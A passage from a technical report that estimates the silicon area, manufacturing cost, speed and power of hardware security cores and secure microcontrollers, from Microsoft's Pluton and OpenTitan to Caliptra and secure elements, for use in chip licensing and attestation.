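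MediaTek used a 40 nm process, according to *Hot Chips 2018*, Cutress's (2018) notes from a chip-design conference. The cost of Pluton's silicon can therefore be estimated from the 40 nm figures of 1.9 to 5 cents per square millimetre. The calculation assumes that the core and engines have 200,000 gates, that each memory bit takes up 0.3 square micrometres, and that the bits fill 70 per cent of the memory's area.

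| Part of the MT3620 | Estimated area | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pluton's core and engines | 0.21 mm² | 0.4–1.1 cents |
| Pluton's 128 KB of memory | 0.45 mm² | 0.8–2.2 cents |
| The chip's 4 MB of main memory | 14.4 mm² | 27–72 cents |

Pluton takes up about 0.66 mm² and costs 1 to 3 cents. The main memory costs more than twenty times as much, and much of it was included because Azure Sphere's operating system runs almost entirely in memory. The customer's own program also uses the Linux processor and its memory, so security doesn't account for all of that cost. Even Pluton alone would be a burden on a very cheap microcontroller, since its area is two thirds that of an entire 1 mm² die.

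Cutress also recorded that the chip draws 7 microwatts in its deepest sleep, about 200 milliwatts with the Wi-Fi off and up to 600 milliwatts in normal use. Microsoft gave no separate figure for Pluton and said it had designed the chip for devices that plug into the wall.

Contacting a server could use more energy than Pluton's circuits. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a secured MCU*, an Azure Sphere device has to attest about once a day because the certificate it receives lasts only that long. If this kept the chip and its radio on for five seconds at 600 milliwatts, it would use 3 joules, five times as much as a day of deep sleep.

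This routine works like a daily licence. The server checks the signed record of the device's software and issues a new certificate only if that software is genuine and up to date. A device without a certificate can still contact the Azure Sphere service to download an update, but it cannot prove to other online services that its software passed the check.

### The price of the service

When Azure Sphere became generally available in 2020, the MT3620 cost less than $8.65, with no ongoing fees, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft Azure Sphere launches in general availability*. CRN's *Microsoft Makes Azure Sphere GA To Secure IoT Devices* reported that the price included the operating system, the security service and updates until July 2031. Microsoft's *Azure Sphere pricing* later raised the upper limit to $8.95 and states that the components are not sold separately.

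That price is weak evidence of what Pluton's circuits cost. Microsoft let chipmakers use the design without paying royalties and planned to charge a one-time fee per device for the service, according to InfoQ (2018). The Register's *Microsoft has designed an Arm Linux IoT cloud chip* (2018) likewise reported that Microsoft would make its money from the cloud service. Cutress recorded a conflicting answer from the conference, that the hardware would be "royalty based", but Microsoft's article also describes it as royalty-free. The free licence applied only to manufacturers making Azure Sphere chips, whose buyers would pay for the service.

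Microsoft hasn't published how it divided the $8.65 price between the physical chip and the software and service. If the chip accounted for $4, which is only a guess, the remaining $4.65 would have paid for more than 11 years of software and service, or about 41 cents a year. Each year would have cost at least twelve times as much as Pluton's silicon. The silicon would have cost more than the software and service only if the chip accounted for nearly the whole price.

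A one-time fee also gives the service provider a fixed income for years of work. On 20 March 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would retire Azure Sphere, explaining that customers could now buy secure microcontrollers from many other companies. MediaTek's chip reached end of life on 31 July 2026, and updates and certificates will stop on 31 July 2031.

Microsoft is therefore keeping the update promise it made at launch, but a device sold in 2026 will get only five years of service. On the same assumption about the chip's price, the device's buyer would pay about $1 a year at the $8.95 ceiling.

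After the service closes, devices will be unable to renew their daily certificates, even if their Pluton hardware still works. Microsoft advises customers whose products must last longer to redesign them around another chip. A licensing scheme for appliances that last 15 or 20 years would have the same problem unless someone paid to keep the issuer running or the chips could accept licences from a successor.

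## Open-source security cores: OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip whose code and keys all its other security checks rely on. Anyone can download the hardware source code, and engineers with the right software can synthesise it (translate it into gates for a particular manufacturing process) and measure the result. The estimates for Apple's Secure Enclave and Microsoft's Pluton depend on guessed gate counts because those designs are closed. OpenTitan and Caliptra are both candidates for the guarantee processor in Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG proposal.

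Google started OpenTitan with outside partners, and the non-profit engineering company lowRISC maintains it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022 for data-centre chips, and an industry group called the CHIPS Alliance publishes it.

Free designs also reduce the fixed development cost, since other companies have already paid for most of the design and testing. OpenTitan runs more than 40,000 tests every night, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). A manufacturer still has to fit the design into its own chip. If that took five person-years at $300,000 each, it would cost $1.5 million, or 15 cents per chip over ten million chips.

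### The Earl Grey chip

Earl Grey is OpenTitan's design for a standalone chip, comparable to a discrete TPM. Its processor, Ibex, is a small 32-bit core that runs at 100 MHz and uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. The chip also has an AES engine, engines called HMAC and KMAC for two families of hash functions, a random number generator, and a programmable public-key engine called OTBN for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. OpenTitan's datasheet lists 1 megabyte of flash, 128 kilobytes of main memory, 32 kilobytes of start-up ROM and 2 kilobytes of fuses.

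In *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024), Ciani, Parisi and colleagues turned Earl Grey into a block that fits inside a larger processor. They laid it out on a 22 nm process as part of a chip for uses such as robots and small drones. The block takes up 1.7 mm² of the 7.28 mm² chip, which is 23 per cent, though they describe it as about 30 per cent.

Assuming a 22 nm wafer costs $4,000 and 85 per cent of its area ends up in working chips, a square millimetre costs 6.7 cents and the block costs about 11 cents.

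| Part of the block | Share of area | Area | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash controller and its memory | about 35% | 0.60 mm² | 4.0 cents |
| OTBN public-key engine | about 11% | 0.19 mm² | 1.2 cents |
| AES, HMAC and KMAC engines | at most 12% | at most 0.20 mm² | at most 1.3 cents |
| Added data-transfer engine and memory | less than 5% | under 0.09 mm² | under 0.6 cents |
| Processor, main memory and everything else | at least 37% | at least 0.63 mm² | at least 4.2 cents |

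Ciani and colleagues don't list the processor separately, but it must be small. Earl Grey has two copies of Ibex, for reasons explained below. Even at a high estimate of 60,000 gates each, they would occupy about 0.03 mm², or 2 per cent of the block. The 128 kilobytes of main memory would need roughly 0.2 mm². Ciani and colleagues don't give a separate figure for countermeasures either, because these are spread through every part of the design.

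The flash controller is so large because the team had no flash memory for this process. They replaced it with ordinary working memory, which takes more space per bit, and cut its main storage to 64 kilobytes. They also replaced the fuses with fixed memory and left out the physical noise source and the analogue sensors that detect abnormal conditions. A product would need all the missing parts, including the flash and fuses, so its cost could be higher or lower than 11 cents.

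Ciani and colleagues consider the block too large for small chips. They suggest shrinking the flash further and removing OTBN, since Ibex can check signatures in software, though more slowly. Without OTBN or any of the flash section, the block would cost about 6 cents and take up 0.92 mm², which is still nearly as large as an entire 1 mm² microcontroller.

One advantage of the embedded block over a TPM or Pluton for licensing is that it can read the whole chip's memory, while the main processor can contact the block only through a mailbox, a small set of shared registers. The block could therefore read a usage counter elsewhere on the chip, but designers would still have to add and protect that counter.

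### Speed and power

Ciani and colleagues compared the cryptographic engines with software on the main processor by counting the clock cycles each needed to process 4 kilobytes of data. The main processor has a target clock speed of 900 MHz and the security block 500 MHz, so the improvement in time is smaller than the improvement in cycles.

| Operation | Speed-up in cycles | Speed-up in time | Speed-up in time, data in main memory |
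|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | 67× | 37× | 14× |
| Keyed hash (HMAC) | 72× | 40× | 18× |
| AES-256 encryption | 44× | 24× | 14× |

The last column is the most realistic for checking the main processor's firmware, because the block has to fetch that firmware from outside. Hashing a megabyte would take about 7 milliseconds instead of 100. The engines matter much less for licences, which are short. Hashing 64 bytes takes about 4 microseconds, mostly for setting up the engine and moving data. These tests did not include public-key signatures, which take far longer than a short hash.

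The 2024 paper gives no power figure. A block of this kind at 22 nm might use 20 to 50 microwatts per megahertz, or 10 to 25 milliwatts at 500 MHz. Infineon's discrete TPM draws up to 116 milliwatts while working. When Earl Grey sleeps, it can shut down almost everything except a small section with 4 kilobytes of memory. In a battery-powered device, standby power would probably matter more than the energy used for a daily licence check, as with the TPM.

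### What Caliptra leaves to its host

Caliptra is designed to be built into a larger chip. It has its own RISC-V processor and cryptographic engines but no flash, and the host chip supplies its firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* also requires the host chip to provide a clock, reset signals, fuse values, and memory circuits suited to its manufacturing process. Caliptra can generate its own random numbers, but the raw noise must come from a source outside the core.

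CHIPS Alliance also leaves analogue circuits, physical countermeasures, factory testing and certification to the chipmaker, so published area figures for Caliptra omit several of the costs described in earlier sections.

Besides attesting, Caliptra version 2 has output wires that let the host's processors run their firmware only after Caliptra has checked it. A licensing scheme could use similar wires to stop a chip from starting without a valid licence, but it would still need a separate meter for ongoing use.

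### Caliptra's size

Caliptra 2.0 had an area of 0.491 mm² when synthesised on a process that the specification describes only as advanced. Memory takes up 0.319 mm², or 65 per cent, not counting the ROM. At 42 cents per square millimetre, the figure used for the H100, Caliptra would cost about 21 cents. It would take up 0.06 per cent of an H100 and about 0.5 per cent of Apple's A19 Pro phone chip.

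Version 1 of Caliptra had a 128-kilobyte mailbox memory, according to CHIPS Alliance, and no engine for quantum-resistant signatures. Subtracting that engine's area from version 2.0 leaves about 0.38 mm², which would cost 16 cents. This is probably an overestimate for version 1, since version 2 also added other functions.

*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) reports 1,640,145 gates for the newest version with all its supporting logic. About 62 per cent of them are in the cryptographic engines and the circuits that store and move keys. These are probably not the gate equivalents used in this report's other estimates. The figure looks like a count of cells, the building blocks that synthesis software places on a chip, because it is close to the 1,559,238 cells in version 2.0. One cell can be as large as several simple gates.

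If the unnamed process is in the 5 nm class, version 2.0's 0.172 mm² of logic holds about 5.4 million gates. That is slightly more than the 5 million assumed in the upper estimate for Apple's enclave, so that estimate looks realistic for a full-featured security processor. The guess of one million gates for Pluton may be too low, but correcting it would add only a couple of cents to the estimated cost.

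Neither core would suit a cheap microcontroller in its present form. On a 40 nm process, the OpenTitan block would need roughly 5 to 7 mm² and Caliptra about 8.5 mm². At the wafer prices used earlier, that area would cost about 10 to 45 cents.

### The cost of hardening

A processor's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, which can reveal secret keys. Designers can prevent this with masking, which splits each secret value into two random-looking shares so that no single circuit handles the value itself. Masking roughly doubles the registers and data paths, and some operations need a constant supply of fresh random bits.

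OpenTitan's AES engine comes in plain and masked versions. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* lists expected sizes of 12,000 to 22,000 gates for the plain version and 112,000 for the masked one, which rises to 136,000 with an extra mode that also authenticates data. The cycle counts come from OpenTitan's *AES HWIP Technical Specification*.

| | Plain AES | Masked AES |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 12,000–22,000 | 112,000 |
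| Area at 40 nm | 0.013–0.023 mm² | 0.12 mm² |
| Silicon cost at 40 nm | 0.06–0.12 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Area at 180 nm | 0.16–0.29 mm² | 1.5 mm² |
| Silicon cost at 180 nm | 0.3–0.6 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Cycles per 16 bytes, 128-bit key | 12 | 56 |

The difference in area is partly due to features other than masking. The unmasked figure covers only 128-bit keys, while the masked figure is for the whole unit, including support for longer keys and a random number generator. *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS* reports that conventional masking more than doubles the area of the substitution circuits, the part of AES that is hardest to mask. Masking alone therefore probably makes an AES engine two to five times as large.

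The extra silicon costs about half a cent at 40 nm, but at 180 nm the masked engine would be larger than an entire 1 mm² microcontroller. The slower speed hardly matters for a short licence, though it would matter for memory encryption.

Designers duplicate logic to detect faults, in which a disturbance makes a processor skip an instruction or calculate a wrong result. Earl Grey's two Ibex cores run the same program in lockstep, and a mismatch raises an alarm. A second core of 60,000 gates would cost about 0.1 cents at 22 nm.

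The much larger OTBN engine is not duplicated but uses selective hardware checks and extra checks in software, which saves about 600,000 gates. The newer version of Earl Grey also protects its working memory by adding 7 check bits to every 32 bits, an increase of 22 per cent. For 128 kilobytes at 22 nm, these check bits would cost about 0.24 cents, more than twice as much as the second processor core.

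An alarm handler collects warnings from the whole chip and triggers a response, such as a reset. The voltage and temperature sensors are analogue circuits. The 22 nm design omits them and Caliptra's users have to supply them, so neither design's area figure includes them.

A chip that only checks licences needs less of this protection. Checking a signature involves no secrets, so masking is unnecessary, but the chip must still prevent an error from turning a failed check into a successful one. Attestation uses a private key, so it benefits from both masking and protection against errors.

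### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. This is a particular problem for licensing hardware, because a chip may have to trust the same built-in public key for 15 or 20 years. ML-DSA, a US standard published in 2024, is one of the main replacements. At its highest security level, an ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 bytes for a common elliptic-curve scheme. The ML-DSA signature is more than twice as long as the longest command that Infineon's SLB9672 accepts.

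OpenTitan's developers are extending OTBN to handle ML-DSA in Earl Grey 2, the next generation of the chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives estimates for each change and converts memory into an equivalent number of gates.

| Change to OTBN | Added gates | Increase in OTBN's area |
|---|---|---|
| Program memory, from 8 to 16 kilobytes | 50,000 | 8% |
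| Data memory, from 4 to 32 kilobytes | 440,000 | 72% |
| Direct connection to the hash engine | 35,000 | 6% |
| Arithmetic on eight numbers at once | 23,000 | 4% |
| Masking accelerator | 57,000 | 9% |
| Total | about 604,000 | 99% |

The engine doubles in size, and memory accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. The additions would cost about 1 cent at 22 nm and 1 to 3 cents at 40 nm. At 180 nm they would take up 8 mm² and cost 15 cents.

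The increase could have been much larger. A protected version of the signing program originally needed 164 kilobytes of data memory. lowRISC reduced this to less than 32 kilobytes, mainly by recalculating intermediate values instead of storing them. This reduction saved the equivalent of about two million gates.

The masking accelerator is also good value. In an earlier test at a lower security level, masking ML-DSA in software alone raised signing time from 4.5 million to 107 million clock cycles. With the accelerator and the other changes, masking adds less than 30 per cent. At 22 nm, the accelerator's 57,000 gates would cost about a tenth of a cent.

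An earlier proposal, *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan*, appeared to need much less extra hardware. It made these and related operations six to nine times as fast while adding less than 12 per cent to the number of cells in OTBN, or under 2 per cent for the whole of Earl Grey. But it didn't protect the calculations with masking, and the cell counts leave out the extra memory.

In lowRISC's *A Side-Channel-Hardened Hardware-Accelerated Implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan*, checking a signature takes about 300,000 cycles, or 2 milliseconds at Earl Grey 2's target of 150 MHz. Signing takes longer, and the time varies, because the algorithm discards unsuitable results and tries again. Each attempt takes about 800,000 cycles, or 5.3 milliseconds, so the average signature, which needs 3.85 attempts, takes about 21 milliseconds. lowRISC has not yet protected the program against faults, and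 doing so may slow it further.

These times are acceptable for daily licences and attestations. In a location check, each extra attempt would add 800 km of uncertainty.

Caliptra 2 uses a separate engine, Adams Bridge, designed for speed. The version in CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* takes up 0.110 mm² at 5 nm, including about 58 kilobytes of memory, and also handles ML-KEM, a related standard for exchanging keys. The timings come from *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026). The 61 microseconds it reports for signing appears to be for a single attempt, because *AdamsBridge SCA Presentation* gives 36,700 cycles per attempt, or 61 microseconds at 600 MHz.

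| | Earl Grey 2 | Caliptra 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | extends an existing engine | adds a dedicated engine |
| Added area in gates, with memory | about 0.6 million | about 3.4 million |
| Approximate silicon cost | 1 cent at 22 nm | 5 cents at 5 nm |
| Clock speed | 150 MHz | 600 MHz |
| Checking a signature | 2 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Average signature | 21 ms | 0.24 ms |

With a dedicated engine, the new signatures can even be faster than the old ones. At 400 MHz, Adams Bridge takes an average of 0.37 milliseconds to produce an ML-DSA signature, according to the presentation, while a signature with a 384-bit elliptic curve takes about 1.8 milliseconds. A server that signs thousands of messages a second would benefit from this speed, but the smaller design would be better for a phone or appliance that checks one licence a day.

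Chips may not need ML-DSA to check licences. The first generation of Earl Grey already uses hardware it has for other purposes to check start-up code with SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. A cheap chip with a hash engine could check licences the same way. However, SLH-DSA signatures are nearly 8 kilobytes even in the smallest standard version, so a sensor with a slow radio would take much longer to receive one than an ML-DSA signature.

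Comparing the two generations of Earl Grey as whole chips would overstate how much the new signatures add to the hardware. According to OpenTitan's datasheet for Earl Grey 2, the chip's working memory grows from 144 to 286 kilobytes, but only 36 of the added 142 kilobytes are in OTBN. Another 38 kilobytes support CHERIoT, an instruction set that prevents common memory errors.

Earl Grey 2 also replaces flash and fuses with resistive memory, a rewritable type that suits newer manufacturing processes. This could let a chip made on an advanced process store a licensing counter without a separate storage chip like the one Apple uses.

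### Products with these designs

OpenTitan reached the market as a separate chip. In March 2026, Google announced that Chromebooks on sale contained the first production version, made by Taiwan's Nuvoton, and that it expected to start using the chip in its data centres later that year. Google calls the design low-cost but gives no price. Chromebooks are inexpensive laptops, which suggests that the chip is cheap enough for low-priced devices.

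OpenTitan also has an official embeddable version, called Darjeeling. In October 2025 the chip company Rivos announced that it had provisioned a root of trust based on this design, according to OpenTitan's timeline.

*Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025) reports that Caliptra 1.0 is already in commercial data-centre chips, but does not name them. Several chipmakers have announced plans to use version 2 in a wide range of products. Version 2.1, which the CHIPS Alliance released in October 2025, adds key management for encrypted storage drives, so Caliptra may soon appear in components that cost far less than an AI accelerator.

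## Microcontrollers costing about a dollar

A gate count can be used to estimate what a security block costs to make, but device makers pay whatever the chip company charges for it. Manufacturers often sell nearly identical microcontrollers with and without security hardware, so the estimate can be checked against market prices. Raspberry Pi's two microcontrollers cost 70 and 80 cents in bulk. The other parts compared here cost about $4 to $6, but they differ from each other in fewer ways than Raspberry Pi's two do, so their price differences are a better measure of the charge for security.

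| Plain part | Part with more security | Main security additions | Quantity | Prices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2040 | RP2350A | signed start-up, one-time memory | 3,400 | $0.70, $0.80 | $0.10 (14%) |
| STM32U575 | STM32U585 | cryptographic engines | 1,080 | $6.15, $6.30 | $0.15 (2.4%) |
| PIC32CM LE00 | PIC32CM LS00 | secure start-up, TrustZone | 10,000 | $4.18, $4.33 | $0.15 (4%) |
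| PIC32CM LS00 | PIC32CM LS60 | a secure element in the package | 10,000 | $4.33, $5.48 | $1.15 (27%) |

The RP prices come from Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, published in mid-2025. The STM32 prices are from 2026 and come from DigiKey's pages for the U575 and U585, both titled *ARM® Cortex®-M33 STM32U5 Microcontroller IC 32-Bit 160MHz 2MB*. EE World Online reported the PIC32CM prices at launch, which was in May 2022 according to Electronics Media's *First MCU with Arm TrustZone technology and secure subsystem* (2022).

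### Ten cents more for twice the silicon

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, released the RP2040 in 2021 and the RP2350 in 2024. The newer chip can refuse to run code that lacks a valid signature. It also has 8 kilobytes of one-time-programmable memory, a random number generator, a SHA-256 engine, TrustZone, and circuits that detect brief disturbances in its power supply.

Raspberry Pi stayed with TSMC's 40 nm process and reports that the die grew from 2.7 to 5.3 mm². At the earlier estimate of 1.9 to 5 cents per square millimetre, the extra silicon costs 5 to 13 cents, so the ten-cent price increase may not cover it.

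Most of the new area has nothing to do with security. Raspberry Pi doubled the working memory to 520 kilobytes, and the added memory alone takes up about 0.9 mm², estimated by the method used for Pluton's memory. It also added more powerful Arm cores, two spare RISC-V cores, a more efficient power supply and extra input and output circuits. If security took up a tenth of the added area, it would cost 0.5 to 1.3 cents per chip.

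Review and certification may have cost more than that. Raspberry Pi paid two outside firms to audit the design and planned an independent laboratory evaluation. If this work cost $200,000, which is only a guess, it would add 5 cents to the cost of each chip over a run of four million, roughly the number of first-generation Pico boards sold in three and a half years.

The price difference between the two chips in shops may not match the manufacturer's. In 2026, SparkFun's *Raspberry Pi RP2350A Microcontroller IC* listed a single chip at $1.20, and its *Raspberry Pi RP2040 Microcontroller IC* listed the older one at $1.00. This 20-cent difference is twice the difference between Raspberry Pi's own prices.

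The RP2350 has no signature engine, so its main processor must check signatures in software. The chip would still be a reasonable starting point for a licensing scheme, since it can block unapproved software and store a public key permanently.

### Two products that are probably one chip

STMicroelectronics (ST), a large European chipmaker, makes the STM32U575 and U585. The two parts in the table have the same processor and package, and both have 2 megabytes of flash. According to ST's *STM32U575/585*, the U585 adds engines for AES and public-key cryptography, and another that decrypts external memory as the chip reads it. At DigiKey, the U585 costs 23 cents more for a single chip, 16 cents more per chip in orders of 100 and 15 cents more per chip in orders of 1,080.

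But STMicroelectronics probably makes one die for both products and disables the cryptographic engines in the chips it sells as U575s. Its notice to customers about a design change lists both under the same die number, Die482 (STMicroelectronics, 2024). They also share a hardware identity code. To confirm that a chip is a U585, customers read that code and check that four bits are set in the chip's system memory (STMicroelectronics, *STM32U585xx security guidance for PSA Certified Level 3 with SESIP Profile*).

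If so, a U575 buyer already pays for the engines' silicon, and enabling them would cost ST almost nothing. Even if ST had to add them, 200,000 gates at 40 nm would cost about 0.4 to 1.1 cents, less than a tenth of the price difference. ST may sell the plain version to attract customers who won't pay for cryptography, or to simplify exports to countries where encryption hardware needs a licence. STMicroelectronics' *STM32U375/385* describes a newer product line divided the same way.

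These prices follow costs only loosely, as ST's own online store shows. The table gives undated prices for 10,000 chips. A "Q" at the end of the name means the chip has a built-in power converter.

| Version | U575 | U585 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pins, no converter (RIT6) | $5.19 | $5.79 | $0.60 |
| 64 pins, with converter (RIT6Q) | $5.37 | $5.68 | $0.31 |
| 100 pins, with converter (VIT6Q) | $5.61 | $5.61 | none |

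The 64-pin prices come from STMicroelectronics' pages *STM32U575RI* and *STM32U585RI*, and the 100-pin prices come from its pages *STM32U5 Series* and *STM32U585VI*. The pages date from different times, so a general price change could account for some of the differences between the U575 and U585. It can't explain why the power converter adds 18 cents to the price of a 64-pin U575 but takes 11 cents off the price of a 64-pin U585, because both prices in each comparison come from the same page.

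A price difference shows what a device maker would pay today to switch to the secure part. It is a much less reliable measure of what the security hardware costs to make. ST can charge 15 cents for circuits that are already on the die, while Raspberry Pi can include new circuits at little or no profit to make its chip more attractive. If a rule required security hardware in every microcontroller, manufacturers could no longer sell a cheaper version without it, and competition might push the extra charge down towards the cost of production. The area of the circuits is therefore a better guide to the cost of such a rule than current price differences.

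### A secure element in the same package

Microchip, an American manufacturer, sells its PIC32CM microcontroller in three variants. The LE00 is general-purpose, the LS00 adds secure start-up and TrustZone, and the LS60 also has an ECC608 secure element in the same package, according to Microchip's *PIC32CM Lx Family of Microcontrollers (MCUs)*.

Secure start-up and TrustZone added 15 cents at launch. In 2026, DigiKey's *ARM® Cortex®-M23 PIC® 32CM LE Microcontroller IC 32-Bit 48MHz 512KB* listed single 64-pin chips at €3.07 for the LE00 and €3.15 for the LS00, a difference of €0.08.

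The secure element added $1.15, nearly eight times as much. Putting a second die in the package accounts for little of this. Raspberry Pi sells versions of the RP2350 with a 2-megabyte flash die stacked inside for 20 cents more, including the flash. A separate secure element also costs less than $1.15. Microchip's ATECC608B, a chip from the same family, is 70.5 cents in quantities of 1,000 or more at the distributor Future Electronics. A device maker might still prefer the combined package because it saves board space and assembly work. The 2022 launch prices date from a worldwide chip shortage, so the difference may be smaller now.

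### Adding a separate secure element

A device maker can also keep its existing microcontroller and put a secure element beside it. Infineon's equivalent of the ATECC608B is the OPTIGA Trust M, which Mouser sold in several versions in 2026.

| Secure element | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microchip ATECC608B | $0.76 | $0.71 | $0.71 |
| Infineon OPTIGA Trust M Express | $1.55 | $1.07 | $0.98 |
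| Infineon OPTIGA Trust M, a dearer version | $2.07 | $1.50 | $1.42 |

In quantities of 1,000, the ATECC608B costs about a third as much as a discrete TPM, and the two Trust M versions cost roughly half to three quarters as much. Even the ATECC608B would nearly double the processor cost of a product built around the 80-cent RP2350A. Large customers might pay 40 or 50 cents under contract, still several times Raspberry Pi's ten-cent increase. The secure elements measure 2 or 3 millimetres on a side and communicate over two wires. The few resistors and capacitors they need might add another cent or two.

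In sleep mode, the ATECC608 draws about 30 nanoamps and at most 150. The Trust M ordinarily draws roughly 70 microamps asleep, several hundred times the ATECC608's maximum, so a battery-powered product would have to switch it off between uses. In its fastest mode, the ATECC608 takes up to about 115 milliseconds to produce an elliptic-curve signature and draws around 14 milliamps. The Trust M takes roughly 60 milliseconds at a similar current.

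With a secure element, as with a TPM, the main processor still has to do the metering. The STM32U5 might need no new circuits for this. Mouser's product summary lists "securable" peripherals, which designers can reserve for the secure world, so protected code could use one of the chip's own timers to count hours of operation.

### Doing the cryptography in software

Running cryptography in software avoids the cost of a second chip. STMicroelectronics timed its own cryptographic library on a U575 running at 160 MHz, without using cryptographic hardware. The times below are for P-256, a common elliptic curve, and for the highest security level of ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant scheme. Each range covers versions of the code that trade speed against either code size or working memory.

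| Operation | Time | Working memory |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 signature | 11–17 ms | about 1.1 KB |
| P-256 signature check | 25–43 ms | 1.3–2.1 KB |
| ML-DSA signature, shortest time | 53–56 ms | 20–58 KB |
| ML-DSA signature check | 38–57 ms | 6–13 KB |

Producing a P-256 signature takes well under half as long in software as on either secure element. Checking a signature takes about twice as long as producing one, so a licence check would take longer than the signing step of an attestation, but neither would be noticeable if done once a day.

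The program code for P-256 signatures takes up 13 to 15 kilobytes, or 16 to 18 kilobytes with hashing and fixed data, which is less than 1 per cent of the U575's flash. In ST's store, a U575 with 2 megabytes of flash costs 39 cents more than one with 1 megabyte, so at that rate the code uses about 0.7 cents' worth of flash. This estimate is uncertain because the smaller version may be the same die with part of its memory disabled. The code adds nothing to the bill of materials for a device with flash to spare.

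ML-DSA needs much more working memory. The fastest version of the signing code would use most of the PIC32CM's 64 kilobytes. ST reports only the shortest signing time it observed. If that time covers a single attempt, signing would take about 200 milliseconds on average, based on lowRISC's average of 3.85 attempts. Checking an ML-DSA signature needs no repeated attempts and takes about as long as checking a P-256 signature. A chip that only checks licences could therefore switch to quantum-resistant signatures in software if it had about 6 kilobytes of working memory free, plus room for the longer licence.

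Hashing takes longer than signing when the firmware is large. ST's library processes about 3.5 megabytes per second, or 45 clock cycles per byte. Hashing 256 kilobytes takes 73 milliseconds, and hashing the whole 2 megabytes of flash takes 0.6 seconds. ST's measurements seem reliable, since *Crypto Benchmark on STM32U5 MCU*, by the software company Oryx Embedded, reports AES encryption at 2.36 megabytes per second, close to ST's 2.4.

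The main disadvantage is that the key is less well protected. On a U575, TrustZone can isolate the key and signing code from ordinary programs, but the calculation still runs on a general-purpose processor. Masking the calculation in software could slow it considerably, as it did for ML-DSA on OpenTitan, but even if it took twenty times as long, a 17-millisecond P-256 signature would take only about a third of a second.

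### One attestation a day on a coin cell

The energy cost of attestation follows from these times. Future Electronics gives the active current of an STM32U5 as down to 19 microamps per megahertz, which is about 3 milliamps at 160 MHz. An attestation that hashes 256 kilobytes of firmware and makes one P-256 signature takes about 90 milliseconds:

energy = 3 volts × 3 milliamps × 0.09 seconds ≈ 0.8 millijoules

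The ATECC608, a secure element, would need up to 4.8 millijoules for the signature alone, about 30 times as much energy as the same signature in software, because it takes longer and draws more current.

A sensor might draw an average of 2 microamps, slightly more than the 1.7 microamps an STM32U5 draws while it sleeps with 16 kilobytes of memory switched on. The sensor would use 48 microamp-hours a day, so a 225 milliamp-hour coin cell would last 12.8 years if it lost no charge by itself. One software attestation uses 0.076 microamp-hours.

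| Addition to the sensor | Extra charge per day | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 12.8 years |
| daily attestation in software | 0.08 µAh | 12.8 years, about a week less |
| ATECC608, always powered | 4.1 µAh | 11.8 years |
| Trust M, always powered | 1,680 µAh | 130 days |
| Trust M, powered for 0.2 seconds a day | 0.8 µAh | 12.6 years |

The ATECC608 row uses the chip's maximum sleep current. At the typical current, the battery would last about 12.5 years. The software estimate uses a best-case current for the STM32U5, but doubling that current would shorten the battery's life by only one more week.

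These figures leave out the radio, which can use more energy than the cryptography. If a sensor had to switch on a short-range radio for one extra second a day at 10 milliamps, the radio would use 2.8 microamp-hours, 36 times as much as the software attestation, and the battery would last 12.1 years. If the sensor instead used Wi-Fi, at 3 joules per attestation as estimated for the MT3620, the battery would last less than two years. A sensor that already transmits every day could avoid much of this extra energy use by adding the attestation to an existing message.

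More frequent attestation would also shorten battery life. Attesting in software every hour would reduce it only to 12.4 years, but attesting every minute would reduce it to 3.9 years, even without counting the radio. Hashing uses four fifths of the energy in each attestation, so if the chip hashed its firmware once at start-up, kept the hash in protected memory and only signed it each minute, the battery would last about 9 years.

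## Microcontrollers and tags costing a few cents

The cheapest microcontrollers cost about one twenty-fifth as much as Raspberry Pi's 70-cent RP2040. One of the best known is the PMS150C, made by the Taiwanese chip company Padauk. Carlson's *What's up with these 3-cent microcontrollers?* (2019) listed it at 3.2 cents each for 100. By November 2024, *PADAUK Tech PMS150C-U06*, a page from the Chinese distributor LCSC, listed it at 3.6 cents each for 100 and 2.6 cents each for 9,000. If higher wafer prices have since raised the cost of its silicon by 15 per cent, that would add less than 0.2 cents per chip.

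The CH32V003, from the Chinese company WCH, costs several times as much and is much more capable. CNX Software's *10 cents CH32V003 RISC-V MCU offers 2KB SRAM, 16KB flash* (2022) reported that WCH's technical director put its price at less than 10 cents without giving a quantity. It costs more in small orders. LCSC's *WCH(Jiangsu Qin Heng) CH32V003F4U6* listed it at 18.9 cents each for 50 in May 2024.

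| | PMS150C | CH32V003 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price found | 2.6 cents | under 10 cents |
| Processor | 8-bit | 32-bit, 48 MHz |
| Program memory | 1 KB, write-once | 16 KB, rewritable |
| Working memory | 64 bytes | 2 KB |
| Pins | 6 or 8 | 8 to 20 |
| Process node | probably 180 nm | probably 130 or 150 nm |
| Die area | roughly 0.45 mm² | about 2 mm² |

The CH32V003's die area and process node come from *WCH $0.10 USD RISC-V MCU* (tim_, 2022), by an electronics forum member who opened one of the chips. The PMS150C's die area is an estimate based on the typical size of its parts at 180 nm. Including the lanes where the saw cuts, each PMS150C would use about 0.56 mm² of wafer, worth about 1 cent. The other 1.6 cents of its price must cover the package, testing and everyone's profit.

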